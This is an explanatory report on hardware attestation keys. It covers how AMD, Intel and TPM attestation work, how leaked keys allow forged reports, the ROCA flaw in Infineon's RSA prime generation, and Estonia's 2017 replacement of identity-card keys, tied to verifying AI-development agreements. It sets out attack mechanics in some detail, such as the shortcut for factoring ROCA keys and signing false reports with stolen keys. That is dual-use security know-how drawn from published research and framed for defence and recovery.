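# Recovering from compromised hardware attestation keys through revocation and re-provisioning

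## What is a hardware attestation key, and what breaks when it leaks?

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip prove what it is and what software it is running to someone who cannot inspect the machine. The chip holds a private cryptographic key, its attestation key, and uses it to sign a short statement called an attestation report. A remote verifier checks the signature and decides whether to trust the machine. Intel and AMD build attestation into their server processors, and Nvidia builds it into its AI chips. Many ordinary computers also contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that signs statements about how the computer booted.

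The main commercial use of attestation is in rented computing. A hospital that processes patient records on a cloud company's server ordinarily has only the company's word that no administrator reads them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Intel sells it as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. Attestation lets the hospital check remotely that the isolation is on and that the right program is running inside it.

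States that signed an agreement to limit AI development would have a similar problem. Each would want evidence about computers in the other's territory but would not want foreign inspectors reading its own code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates about their workloads, starting with a declaration of whether each job is training or inference (running a finished model). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware that would restrict chips to approved functions, for example by refusing any training run spread over more than 16 processors. Attestation would show that the firmware is in place. Both proposals depend on keys staying secret inside chips that the inspected state owns and has time to take apart.

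### One attestation from start to finish

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A successful check shows that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer was.

AMD's scheme is a convenient example because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it in full. During manufacture, AMD burns a root secret into fuses in the silicon, and by design no software can read it. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, derives the attestation key from the root secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. The derivation is one-way, so someone who learns the key for one firmware version cannot work out the key for another. Each chip's key is unique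 and changes whenever the chip's security firmware changes.

A verifier that has never seen this chip relies on a chain of certificates to decide whether to accept its public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the individual chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and the chip's certificate lasts seven and contains its hardware identifier and firmware versions. The verifier keeps its own copy of AMD's root public key and checks each certificate in turn, starting from that key. It has to trust the root key without further proof, which makes AMD the root of trust.

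When a customer starts a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, on the AMD server, the secure processor loads the machine's memory and computes a hash of it, a fixed-length fingerprint. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different fingerprint. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The secure processor puts the fingerprint, the nonce, the firmware versions and the chip's identifier into a report of about one kilobyte and signs it. The nonce prevents the operator from answering with an old report made before any tampering. The report can also include the fingerprint of an encryption key that the virtual machine has just generated, so the verifier knows that its connection ends inside that virtual machine.

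The verifier fetches the certificates, checks the chain and the signature, and then has to read the report, a step that is easy to neglect. A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, so the verifier must still compare the fingerprint with one it computed beforehand from the software it expects. Costan and Devadas point out in *Intel SGX Explained* that the machine's owner can load any software, and that customers protect themselves by withholding their data when the fingerprint is wrong. A match identifies the program at launch but doesn't show whether the program has bugs or whether an intruder has broken into it since.

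### Versions and revocation lists

The report includes firmware versions because firmware has flaws. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security claim. Designers try to keep it small. Costan and Devadas note that TPM attestation originally covered all the software on a computer, whereas an SGX report covers only the protected program and its private data. Each updatable part of the TCB has a security version number, which the manufacturer raises when an update fixes a security flaw and never lowers. The verifier sets a minimum version and rejects reports below it. Intel's verification service compares the versions for its customers and returns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

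According to Intel's documentation for that service, most of the TCB can change after sale, but the processor's circuitry and the fuses that hold its keys cannot. Much of what happens after a compromise depends on whether the flaw is in a part that can be changed.

An issuer that must withdraw a certificate before it expires publishes a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers must no longer accept. The list has no effect on a verifier that does not fetch it. In late 2025, researchers put a bot online that produced false reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its lists, but warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot would keep accepting the reports because the tool came with an old copy of the list.

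AMD's revocation lists seem unable to single out one chip, because the standard format identifies a certificate by its serial number and AMD's specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. The lists can still revoke an intermediate key, and with it a whole product family. Asad and colleagues nonetheless tell verifiers to check the list for the chip's certificate. To block a single AMD chip, a verifier could keep its own blocklist of hardware identifiers.

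### Why a leaked attestation key is worse than a leaked password

Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports that the verifier has no other way to check. The thief writes a report containing the fingerprint of the approved software, the current firmware version and the verifier's fresh nonce, then signs it. The thief can do this on a laptop with no TEE, and the approved software need not be running anywhere. The report passes every check described above because the key is real, its certificate leads to the real root, and the thief can sign each new nonce on demand. The customer then sends its secrets over an encrypted connection to the thief, who can read them.

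In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) signed arbitrary reports with a key from an Intel server that had the status "UpToDate".

An attacker can also use one leaked key for any number of fake machines. With AMD's usual certificates, these machines would all have to show the same chip identifier, which an alert verifier could notice. AMD also offers cloud companies a certificate that omits the identifier for privacy, so verifiers can't use it to detect the fakes.

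Under an AI agreement, the machine's owner could be the one who steals the key. A state that extracted a key from one of its own chips could use it to sign false reports of permitted work while its chips did something else, and it would have no reason to disclose that the key was compromised.

### Four kinds of failure

Some keys are insecure from the moment they are generated. A faulty generator may draw keys from so narrow a range that an attacker can compute the private key from the public one without touching the device. The ROCA flaw, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, was of this kind. Correcting the generator is necessary but doesn't fix the keys it has already made, so every affected device needs a new key and a new certificate. The chip can stay if it can generate keys by another method or accept one from outside; otherwise it needs replacing. *Remote ATtestation procedureS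 (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference design for the field, allows both ways of supplying a new key. A key made outside the device must be kept secret until it is inside, and a key made inside must be certified without an attacker substituting a different public key. The issuer is not at fault and can keep issuing certificates.

A sound key can leak through a flaw that an update can fix, as in Foreshadow, a 2018 attack on SGX, and ÆPIC Leak. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recounts that in ÆPIC Leak, Intel processors failed to clear part of an internal register. An attacker with only software access could extract secrets from running programs and forge attestation reports. The remedy is to patch the chip and then have the same issuer give it a new key. This works only if the attacker did not also obtain whatever the new key is derived from.

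Recovery is harder when the attacker has physical access to the chip. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on equipment that reads the traffic between processor and memory, and Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption they exploited. The issuer can revoke the one stolen key, but giving the same chip a new key achieves little while the chip stays in the same hands, because its holder can repeat the theft. Replacing the chip with one of a different design helps, as does keeping the machine in a guarded building. Manufacturers do not promise that their products will resist such attacks, and Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP's users must trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to carry them out. A cloud customer may well accept that, but under a treaty, whether the host can be trusted is the very question in dispute.

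Leaking a chip's root secret is worse than leaking its attestation key, because an attacker with the root secret can derive the attestation key for every firmware version, including versions the manufacturer has yet to release. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this using only software on AMD's Milan server chips. A patch may block their method, but it can't change the secret stored in the fuses, so a chip whose secret has already leaked needs replacing. Some newer designs offer a way to recover. With Caliptra, described in a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, the buyer can burn a second random value into the chip on delivery. A key derived from both values stays safe even if someone copied the factory secret in transit.

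Anyone who has the issuer's own signing key can certify chips that do not exist. If that key leaks, every certificate from the issuer becomes doubtful, and patching devices does not help because the devices are not defective. Verifiers have to adopt a new issuer, which must then work out which devices are genuine without relying on the old certificates. The Open Compute Project's draft has data-centre operators prepare for this by issuing their own certificates when the hardware arrives. They rely on the manufacturer's certificate only once, on that day, so a later compromise does not affect the machines already enrolled. An issuer can also misuse its own key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design of attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid reports for a false TEE, although this would not by itself let them read the contents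 of an honest one already running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a rival of the United States would have to take that possibility seriously from the first day of an agreement.

### Patching, revoking and re-provisioning

News reports often say that a manufacturer has "fixed" a compromise, which can mean patching, revocation or re-provisioning. Patching closes the flaw, but the attacker still has any keys already copied. Revocation makes verifiers reject those keys, so the legitimate device they belong to can't attest either until it is re-provisioned with new keys and certificates. If the device hasn't been patched, the new keys can be stolen too.

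Different parties carry out these steps at different times. In the recovery that Intel began in August 2025, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*, operators had to get updated firmware from the companies that built their computers. Intel issued new certificates and new reference data for verifiers on August 12, but verifiers that did not specifically request the new data were due to receive it a year later.

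Some attestation keys depend on the firmware version. When an AMD machine takes a security update, its secure processor derives a new key and, after a changeover period, stops signing with the old one. The Open Compute Project calls the old certificate "deactivated" and cautions that this is not revocation, because the certificate becomes usable again if the firmware goes back to its earlier state. A thief's copy of the old key can also still sign. A verifier can reject that key by requiring a minimum firmware version, because the key's certificate contains the old version number and the thief cannot alter it. Raising the minimum blocks every key stolen from the old firmware, on every chip, even if the verifier doesn't know whose keys they were, but it also blocks honest operators who have not yet installed the update.

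## What went wrong with the keys that Infineon chips generated?

An RSA key pair begins with two large secret primes, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. Anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key, but no published method recovers them from N in practical time if they are large and random.

Infineon's chips did not choose the primes for their keys randomly enough. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), whose title gave the flaw the name ROCA, traced it to a software library on the company's security chips. The library had been in use since 2012 at the latest, and the researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, login tokens and TPMs.

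### How the library built its primes

The usual way to find a large prime is to draw a random number, test it, and try another if it fails. This is slow on a smart card's small processor. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* describes a faster algorithm, "Fast Prime", for uses where time is short. Nemec and colleagues never saw its code. They worked out from the statistics of many exported keys that every prime had the form

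p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is a fixed product of consecutive primes starting at 2 (2 · 3 · 5 · 7 and so on), and only k and a vary from key to key. No power of 65537 shares a factor with M, so a candidate built this way is never divisible by any of the small primes in M. This saves time because the chip never has to test numbers with those factors.

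Generating primes this way reduces their randomness. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is about 1,024 bits long, and M, the product of the first 126 primes, is 971 bits long. CRoCS's *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020), a presentation by the Masaryk University group that discovered the flaw, gives the length of k as 54 bits and a as 256 bits. The chip therefore chose each prime with about 310 random bits.

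An attacker can avoid trying all 2^310 possibilities, which would be infeasible, by guessing only a and computing k with a method due to the mathematician Don Coppersmith. The method computes the rest of a prime once about half of its bits are known, and knowing the remainder of p after division by M is as useful as knowing 971 bits. This approach still requires about 2^255 guesses.

Nemec and colleagues made the attack practical by noticing that M, at 971 bits, is far longer than the 512 bits the method needs. An attacker can drop some of the small primes from M, and p will still leave a power of 65537 when divided by the smaller product. These powers repeat in a cycle, which gets much shorter if the attacker drops the right primes. With 512-bit keys, dropping the prime 167 makes the cycle 83 times shorter and loses only about seven bits. For 2048-bit keys, the researchers reduced the search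 to about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second. The search would take one processor core 141 years, or a thousand cores less than two months.

### Why some longer keys were weaker

The paper's estimates, at 2017 prices, are for the worst case. On average an attacker would need half as much.

| Key length (bits) | Guesses | Time on one core | Cost on rented Amazon servers |
|---|---|---|---|
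| 512 | 2^19 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 2^99 | 2.8 × 10^25 years | $8.1 × 10^27 |
| 4096 | 2^55 | 1.3 × 10^9 years | $3.7 × 10^11 |

An attacker such as a state, which would own the computers and break many keys, would pay mainly for electricity, about $944 for each 2048-bit key.

The 2048-bit figure is partly an extrapolation. The team broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048 bits, it generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, picked the 24 that it knew would take the least work, and broke each within a week. The estimate is more likely too high than too low, because the paper's abstract puts the worst case below 100 years. CERT Coordination Center's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) also reports that an independent team had a more successful attack by early November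 2017.

Longer RSA keys from the Infineon library were not always stronger. A 4096-bit key was far weaker than a 3072-bit key, and a 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one, because the library increased M in steps. A 3072-bit key used the same 971-bit M as a 2048-bit key, but Coppersmith's method needed 768 of those bits, so the attacker could discard very little. At 4096 bits the library switched to an M of 1,962 bits, of which the attacker needed only 1,024. A 3936-bit key, just below the switch, would have required 984 bits, more than the 971 in M, so the method failed. Nemec and colleagues recommended 3936-bit or 3072-bit keys to anyone who had to keep generating keys on an affected chip.

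### Recognising a weak key

The public key has the same structure. Both primes leave the same remainder as some power of 65537 when divided by M, so their product N does too. This limits the remainders N can leave when divided by the primes in M, to 1 or 10 for 11, and to 1, 10 or 26 for 37. A sound key can leave any of ten remainders when divided by 11 and any of 36 when divided by 37, so about one in sixty would pass both checks. When every prime in M is checked, a random 512-bit key has about a one in 2^154 chance of passing.

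The test takes microseconds on a laptop. It flagged all 3 million keys from the flawed library and none of a million keys from OpenSSL, a common software library. Passing the test rules out only this flaw. Nemec and colleagues warn that a slightly different generator could avoid the pattern the test detects and still produce keys vulnerable to a variant of the attack.

### Repairing the TPMs

ROCA affected only some of the kinds of key that a TPM holds. The chip itself generates its attestation keys and its storage root key, and on affected chips these were weak. The storage root key encrypts other keys that the TPM stores outside itself. Chromium's *Trusted Platform Module firmware vulnerability* warned Chromebook owners that an attacker who broke an attestation key could impersonate the device from another machine. Nemec and colleagues examined 41 laptop models and found that ten produced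 weak keys.

Owners of other affected devices could switch to elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect, or generate an RSA key elsewhere and import it. Older TPMs had fewer options because version 1.2 of the TPM specification supports only 2048-bit RSA. Infineon released new firmware for TPMs already in use, although Nemec and colleagues had expected organisations to have to replace whole laptops. Smart cards with the library in read-only memory could not be updated.

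The new firmware changed how the TPM generates keys but left existing keys in place. In *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017), Microsoft told users to update the firmware, clear the TPM to erase its keys, and enrol again in every service that had relied on them. It also told companies that issue their own certificates to find and revoke those belonging to weak TPM keys. Anyone who updated the firmware before Windows could no longer tell whether the machine had been affected. Microsoft's checking script looked up which firmware had been running when the TPM was last cleared, and reported that the TPM needed clearing again if that version differed from the current one.

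Unlike with AMD's server processors, updating the firmware on these TPMs did not give them a new key. A verifier that checked only the firmware version would have accepted a patched TPM that was still signing with a weak key, so it had to test the key as well.

Many owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to pass on the update. In the meantime, Windows could generate keys in software, which were strong but no longer tied to the chip. Such keys may be adequate for logging in to a company network, but not for attestation, because a key that can be moved to another machine doesn't reliably identify the machine using it.

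On Chromebooks the update erased all data on the device, so Google left users to start it themselves and advised those who did not use the affected features to skip it. According to Chromium, a bug left the old, weak storage root key in place on a small number of devices that completed the update after a failed first attempt. Google later had to ask the users of those devices to reset them again.

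### The keys Infineon had certified

Every TPM also has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer installs and certifies to prove that the TPM is genuine. Nemec and colleagues point out that if the endorsement keys had been weak, an attacker could have used one to make remote systems trust a key made outside any TPM. New firmware would not have helped, because the owner cannot change the endorsement key.

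The endorsement keys were not weak. According to Infineon, the factory generated them with the slower, ordinary algorithm. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) later independently found no trace of the flaw in endorsement keys from chips that otherwise produced weak keys, although its sample had only two from the vulnerable firmware. The evidence suggested that Infineon made the keys outside the chip and then inserted them, which seems to have protected them from the flaw. Early TPM specifications had forbidden this so that the private key would never exist outside the chip. Later revisions allowed it because generating keys on the chips made each production batch wait for its slowest chip to find its primes.

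Recovery depended on that luck. An affected TPM could still prove that it was a genuine Infineon chip, so an issuer could certify a new attestation key for it remotely. Microsoft used the same fallback in its service for checking the health of company computers. It told organisations that ran the service themselves to validate devices by the endorsement key's certificate instead of the attestation key's.

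### How the flaw passed certification

Affected products carried some of the industry's most respected security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, a laboratory evaluates a product and a government body certifies the result. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the library, and according to Infineon, the certification process revealed no mathematical weakness. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied only compiled code, even for certification. That may have made the shortcut harder to spot, but the discoverers had no source code either. A laboratory that had divided a few hundred of the library's primes by 11 would have seen only two remainders.

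Other certified products have had flaws too. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) describes a remote attack that extracted private keys from a certified STMicroelectronics TPM by timing its signatures, and calls for evaluation that keeps up with new attacks. Svenda and colleagues found a bias in the signatures of a certified Nuvoton TPM. It was too small to exploit by known methods, but they thought the evaluators should have caught it. They also searched the public certification documents of selected TPMs for an account of how the cryptography had changed after earlier flaws, and found none.

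A certificate is evidence that evaluators examined one version of a product and did not find a disqualifying weakness. BSI's certificates state that they apply only to a specific version in its evaluated configuration and do not endorse the product. Certification records also did not make the flawed library easy to trace. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of such records, the main public vulnerability database mentioned TPMs but left out the smart cards. Searching the Common Criteria portal for the library's name returned three certificates, while searching for its version number returned 32.

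### A test that also helps attackers

Anyone who has the public half of a ROCA key can tell that it is weak, whereas a stolen key looks the same as a safe one. Defenders could therefore list the affected keys without waiting for Infineon or for signs of misuse. Nemec and colleagues tested a sample of Estonian identity-card keys this way and found that more than half were weak. On the day of the announcement, Hardeman (2017) asked in *Efficient test for weak RSA keys generated in Infineon TPMs / smartcards*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, whether certificate issuers should have to run the test before signing any key.

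Attackers can use the same list. Among 4.7 million keys that programmers used to log in to the code-sharing site GitHub, the researchers found 447 with the flaw, 237 of them of a length they could break. The test lets an attacker spend $40,000 on the most valuable of those 237 keys instead of having no idea which key to attack. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) acknowledged this use in *ROCA*, their public notice, when they released the test.

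Testing a public key requires having it, and TPM keys are rarely public, so the researchers had to go from laptop to laptop. States that used attestation to check an AI agreement could keep a shared register of the public keys in all declared chips. Either side could then run a new test on the whole register within minutes, but the register would also give each side a list of targets in the other's territory. The idea of a register is an inference from ROCA and not part of any treaty proposal discussed so far.

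Nemec and colleagues also suggest having two independent implementations generate each key together, so that a flaw in one does not by itself make the key insecure. In one such scheme, by Parsovs, the card's manufacturer and its holder each contribute half of a 4096-bit key. Rival states might also want this because neither would have to trust the other's generator. However, such schemes require changes to existing protocols, and some are very slow on small chips.

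### If the algorithm itself had failed

ROCA was a flaw in one way of choosing primes, and RSA signatures made with properly generated keys remained secure. A fast way to forge RSA signatures in general would defeat even carefully generated keys. Attestation keys, endorsement keys and the issuers' root keys would all fail together, leaving a device with no trustworthy key for requesting a new one.

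Recovery would require installing a different algorithm in every device, generating new keys with it, and giving verifiers new root keys and software. Delivering the update would also be risky. A device normally recognises genuine firmware by the manufacturer's signature, and if that signature used the broken algorithm, an attacker could sign firmware too. The manufacturer would have to deliver the update before forgery became practical, or have someone it trusted install it by hand.

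Some hardware could not take the update, including cards with their code in read-only memory and probably TPMs limited to 2048-bit RSA by their specification. Newer TPMs support more algorithms, and some have a second endorsement key based on elliptic curves. A chip with both keys could keep attesting if only RSA were broken, but a large quantum computer would break both algorithms. If an AI agreement relied on chips whose only signature algorithm was fixed in the silicon, a break in that algorithm would force the parties to replace every chip or find another way to verify.

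## How did Estonia replace the keys of its identity cards in 2017?

Estonia had to replace ROCA keys across the country. Nearly all of its 1.3 million people carry a state identity card, whose chip holds two private keys, one for logging in to websites and one for making legally binding signatures. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card. Its keys are not attestation keys, because they identify people rather than processors, but Estonia faced the same problem of getting new keys into chips that people already held and stopping verifiers from accepting the old ones.

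Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board issues the identity cards, and the Information System Authority (RIA) manages their software and security. A private company, SK ID Solutions, signs the certificates. Another company, Gemalto, made the cards and used the flawed Infineon chips in them from October 2014.

### From warning to suspension

The discoverers of ROCA warned RIA on 30 August 2017, and the government told the public on 5 September. The government also closed the public database of cardholders' certificates, because an attacker needs the public key to compute the private one. According to the University of Tartu's course notes *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), this made it harder to compile a list of targets but did not protect the weak keys. Anyone who had already copied the database still had it. The recipient of a signed document also gets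 the signer's public key, which is needed to check the signature.

RIA meanwhile developed a software update. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on 32 interviews with people who handled the case, describes a race to finish before 30 October, when the discoverers were due to publish their full method. The update came out on 25 October, and mass renewal began on 31 October (RIA, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017).

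Officials had planned to restrict unrenewed cards from the second week of November, but on 2 November the government brought the date forward. The Board suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards at midnight on 3 November. Holders could still renew until 31 March 2018, and on 1 April the Board revoked the certificates of unrenewed cards.

Official counts of the affected cards range from 750,000 to 800,000, apparently because they refer to different dates. On 5 September ERR News (2017), the news service of Estonia's public broadcaster, reported that the flaw affected 750,000 cards then valid. Estonia went on issuing flawed cards until 25 October, which brought the total to about 800,000. By the evening of 2 November, according to ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight*, holders had renewed nearly 40,000 of them, leaving the 760,000 that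 the Board suspended. This account is pieced together from separate statements, but the final counts support it. Holders renewed 494,000 cards and the Board revoked the certificates of almost 300,000, for a total of about 800,000.

### Why the cards could be repaired

Replacing every card would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair. The state would have had to choose a new chip, write and test its software, have it certified, buy the cards, and hand them out through police offices with few staff.

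Estonia could repair the existing chips because they also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. Cybernetica considered keeping RSA with a different key length but rejected this, partly because the chip could not generate 3072-bit keys. Estonia also could not generate sound RSA keys elsewhere and load them onto the cards, because a card's signatures were legally binding only if its keys were generated on the card and never left it. From the curves available on the chip, the team chose P-384, mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it.

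Estonia also had a way to deliver the repair, because cardholders had been able to update their certificates from a home computer with a card reader since March 2016. The state had built this system to fix a much smaller problem, a single wrongly encoded bit in the public key that future versions of Chrome would have rejected. It used the system again in 2017 to replace certificates that depended on an outdated hash function.

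The ROCA update did more than earlier updates. It replaced part of the card's firmware, had the chip generate a new elliptic-curve key pair, and requested a certificate for the new public key from SK ID Solutions. Cardholders therefore got the patch and the new keys in one session, whereas owners of affected TPMs needed several separate steps.

Most of the software that checked Estonian signatures could already handle elliptic curves, because Mobile-ID, a separate system that keeps a person's keys on a phone's SIM card, had moved to them some years earlier. Developers still had to change the card's drivers, service providers' websites and the tool for encrypting files. RIA sent test cards to service providers so they could find problems before the release. Some gaps remained, and Mac users were due to lose the ability to encrypt documents for about a month.

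### Suspension instead of revocation

A service that checks certificates properly rejects both suspended and revoked ones. In Estonia, revocation permanently ended a card's electronic use, so people who missed the July 2017 deadline for replacing their outdated certificates had to get a new card. Cardholders could still renew a card with suspended certificates from home, so suspension let the government block attackers immediately without sending 760,000 people to a police office.

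Suspending the certificates also avoided a legal difficulty. The Identity Documents Act lets the Board revoke a certificate if there is reason to believe someone could use the private key without the holder's consent. According to a news report reprinted in Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper, Board officials said before the suspension that the discoverers' findings did not meet this test, but that a single cracked card would oblige them to revoke all 750,000. On that reading, the Board had to wait for a successful attack and then take the most disruptive step available. The government instead suspended the certificates without waiting for an attack.

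Because a certificate's suspension can be reversed, a signature made during the suspension might appear valid after it ends. Estonian law makes such a signature invalid, but in 2019 researchers at the University of Tartu showed that the recorded time of a signature could be updated afterwards. The risk was small in 2017 because renewed cards received new certificates and did not need the old ones.

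RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that other countries revoked their affected certificates, and lists ten more places with the flawed chip in identity documents, including Slovakia, Austria and Spain. Revocation stops attackers just as quickly, but the disruption it causes depends on how many people use the cards. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, complained in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* that other countries were staying silent about the flaw. A Twitter user quoted by Global Voices suggested that people elsewhere had the cards but never used them. If so, those governments could revoke certificates with little disruption, while Estonia could not. RIA's favourable comparison deserves some caution because the agency was judging its own performance.

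### Renewing half a million cards

The remote-update system worked, but Estonia had not built it for so many people at once. In ERR News' *RIA*, the authority's director general, Taimar Peterkop, warned that only about 1,000 people could update at a time and many would have to try again later. Technical problems appeared as soon as mass renewal began. Two days later, the prime minister, Jüri Ratas, announced the suspension and apologised to those who had been unable to update.

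For the first weekend, the government limited renewal to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work. They included doctors, justice officials and registry staff, and police offices served them first, according to a government statement on ID.ee (2017), the state's website for the card. The Board also extended its opening hours, opened at weekends and set up temporary counters in shopping centres.

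| Date | Cards renewed so far |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | nearly 40,000 |
| 9 November 2017 | about 180,000 |
| 8 December 2017 | about 327,000 |
| 31 March 2018 | 494,000 |

Holders renewed about 20,000 cards a day in the week after the government announced the suspension, and about 5,000 a day over the following month. Losing access to services probably prompted many people to renew, although the first days of any such campaign would have been busy.

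Most people renewed their cards at home. Of the roughly 180,000 cards renewed by 9 November, holders had updated about 144,500 remotely and 35,000 at police offices, according to ERR News' *Ratas*. The final proportions may have differed, because that week included the weekend reserved for priority users. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reports that another 18,000 cards could not be updated remotely because they predated the remote system, so their holders had to visit an office, where staff used a different method.

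Mobile-ID gave some people another way to log in and sign, but it could not replace the card for everyone. Its user base grew by 26,000, reaching 160,000 by early December, but Estonians had used about 520,000 identity cards electronically over the previous year, and some services accepted only the card.

RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that holders had renewed 95% of the cards in electronic use. The renewed cards made up about 62% of all affected cards. Most of the almost 300,000 unrenewed cards had not been used electronically for a year, and they remained valid as identity and travel documents. About 30,000 of them had been used electronically at least once.

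A Board official said in the same announcement that the flaw had not affected the use of online services. That seems too generous. *Management of National eID Infrastructure as a State-Critical Asset and Public-private Partnership* (Lips, Tsap and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors could not log in to look up patients' records, and the health minister had warned on 2 November of disruption in hospitals.

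### Did the government wait too long?

Estonia left the weak keys in use for nine weeks after the first warning. Throughout September and October, officials called the risk theoretical. When the discoverers published a summary of the flaw on 16 October, RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) quoted the Board as saying the findings gave it no reason to suspend or revoke anything.

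Others doubted this from the start. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that the situation was worse than politicians were admitting. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later welcomed the suspension but wrote that "tremendous damage could already have been done", as SC Magazine (2017) reported.

The government's best defence is that it had no repair to offer before 25 October. Suspending the cards in September would have cut off hundreds of thousands of people for weeks, along with much of the health service, the tax system and the government's document exchange. Some officials wanted to stop internet voting in the local elections that October, but Carmichael (2025), in *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia*, found from interviews that colleagues quickly dismissed the idea. One former official was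 more worried about financial crime than about the vote. The cost of the attack partly supports that view. At an average of $20,000 a key on rented computers, forging 1,000 votes would have cost about $20 million, although a state with its own machines would have paid far less.

Officials said they acted in November because the full paper, published on 30 October, showed that the flaw was easier to exploit than they had believed. Peterkop added that malware to exploit it was now available, though nobody knew whether it worked. He later told Carmichael that an exploit had gone on sale on the dark web after the decision to suspend.

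The publication of the attack method explains the timing of the suspension better than a fall in the attack's cost. SC Magazine linked the suspension to a faster attack by Bernstein and Lange, but they announced it on 5 November, two days after the suspension, and Cybernetica puts the improvement at only 5 to 25%. Publication made the most difference to criminals, and the government said that the flaw had come to the attention of international cybercrime networks. A foreign intelligence service might have discovered the method long before, in which case the cards were no safer from it in September than in November.

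RIA says it knows of no card being misused, but misuse could have gone undetected. An attacker who had computed a private key would not need the card or its PIN and would look like the real holder to every service. SK ID Solutions logs a certificate check each time someone signs, but a forged signature would produce the same kind of entry as a genuine one. Complaints would probably have revealed mass abuse, though a few carefully chosen victims might never have noticed.

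### The lessons Estonia drew

In May 2018, RIA recommended that European countries review how they share information about such flaws, because it had learned of this one from academics after the official channels and the vendors had failed to warn it. It also argued for alternatives to the card, since paper and face-to-face checks could no longer replace it for most services. RIA noted that the damage would have been much worse if the card's firmware had contained only one cryptographic library.

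RIA acknowledged that a government cannot fully solve problems in technology it merely buys, and suggested that governments combine their influence over how such products are developed, bought and certified. It also recommended involving the public and the press. Peterkop said in Global Government Forum's *From digital ID to the coronavirus pandemic and Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2023) that people used the card more after the crisis than before, and he attributed this to the publicity.

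Cybernetica gave more practical advice. It recommended more capacity to update cards remotely and to replace them, contracts that oblige suppliers to act quickly in an emergency, and cards that can support algorithms not yet invented. Ratas also said the state needed to get better at updating cards.

Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, was less sure that Estonia had learned from its mistakes. In an interview with Harrik for the Estonian outlet Novaator, he said that similar incidents had recurred because nobody investigated them sufficiently. In 2012 officials had found a flaw in every card issued in 2011, which could be exploited only by someone who had the card, and kept the details from the public. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) also found that the manufacturer had broken the rules by generating some private keys outside the chip. In several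 cases it had put the same key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other. Security audits had missed the off-chip key generation for five years.

### What would differ between rival states

Estonia's recovery depended on one government being able to give orders to almost everyone involved. The government issued the cards, regulated the companies that certified them and ran many of the services that accepted them. SK ID Solutions was a private company, but the law required it to revoke certificates when a competent authority asked. Even so, Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees complained that responsibility was scattered among agencies, and they never used the formal emergency plan. They improvised what one called a "this-is-not-a-crisis" protocol, which worked because the people involved knew one another. Rival states checking compliance with an AI agreement would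 have neither a common government nor that familiarity. The Estonian sources do not discuss treaties, so this comparison is an inference.

Cardholders also wanted the repair to work, because without it they could not reach their bank or sign a contract. They let a government program replace their cards' firmware without inspecting it. A state asked to install a rival's firmware in its AI chips would worry about what else the update did. It might also prefer to keep a weak attestation key, which would let it forge reports about its own chips. Closing a public database would not hinder it, since it would already have the chips and their public keys. A period like the nine weeks in which Estonia kept its cards working would give such a state time to forge reports that the other side had agreed to accept.

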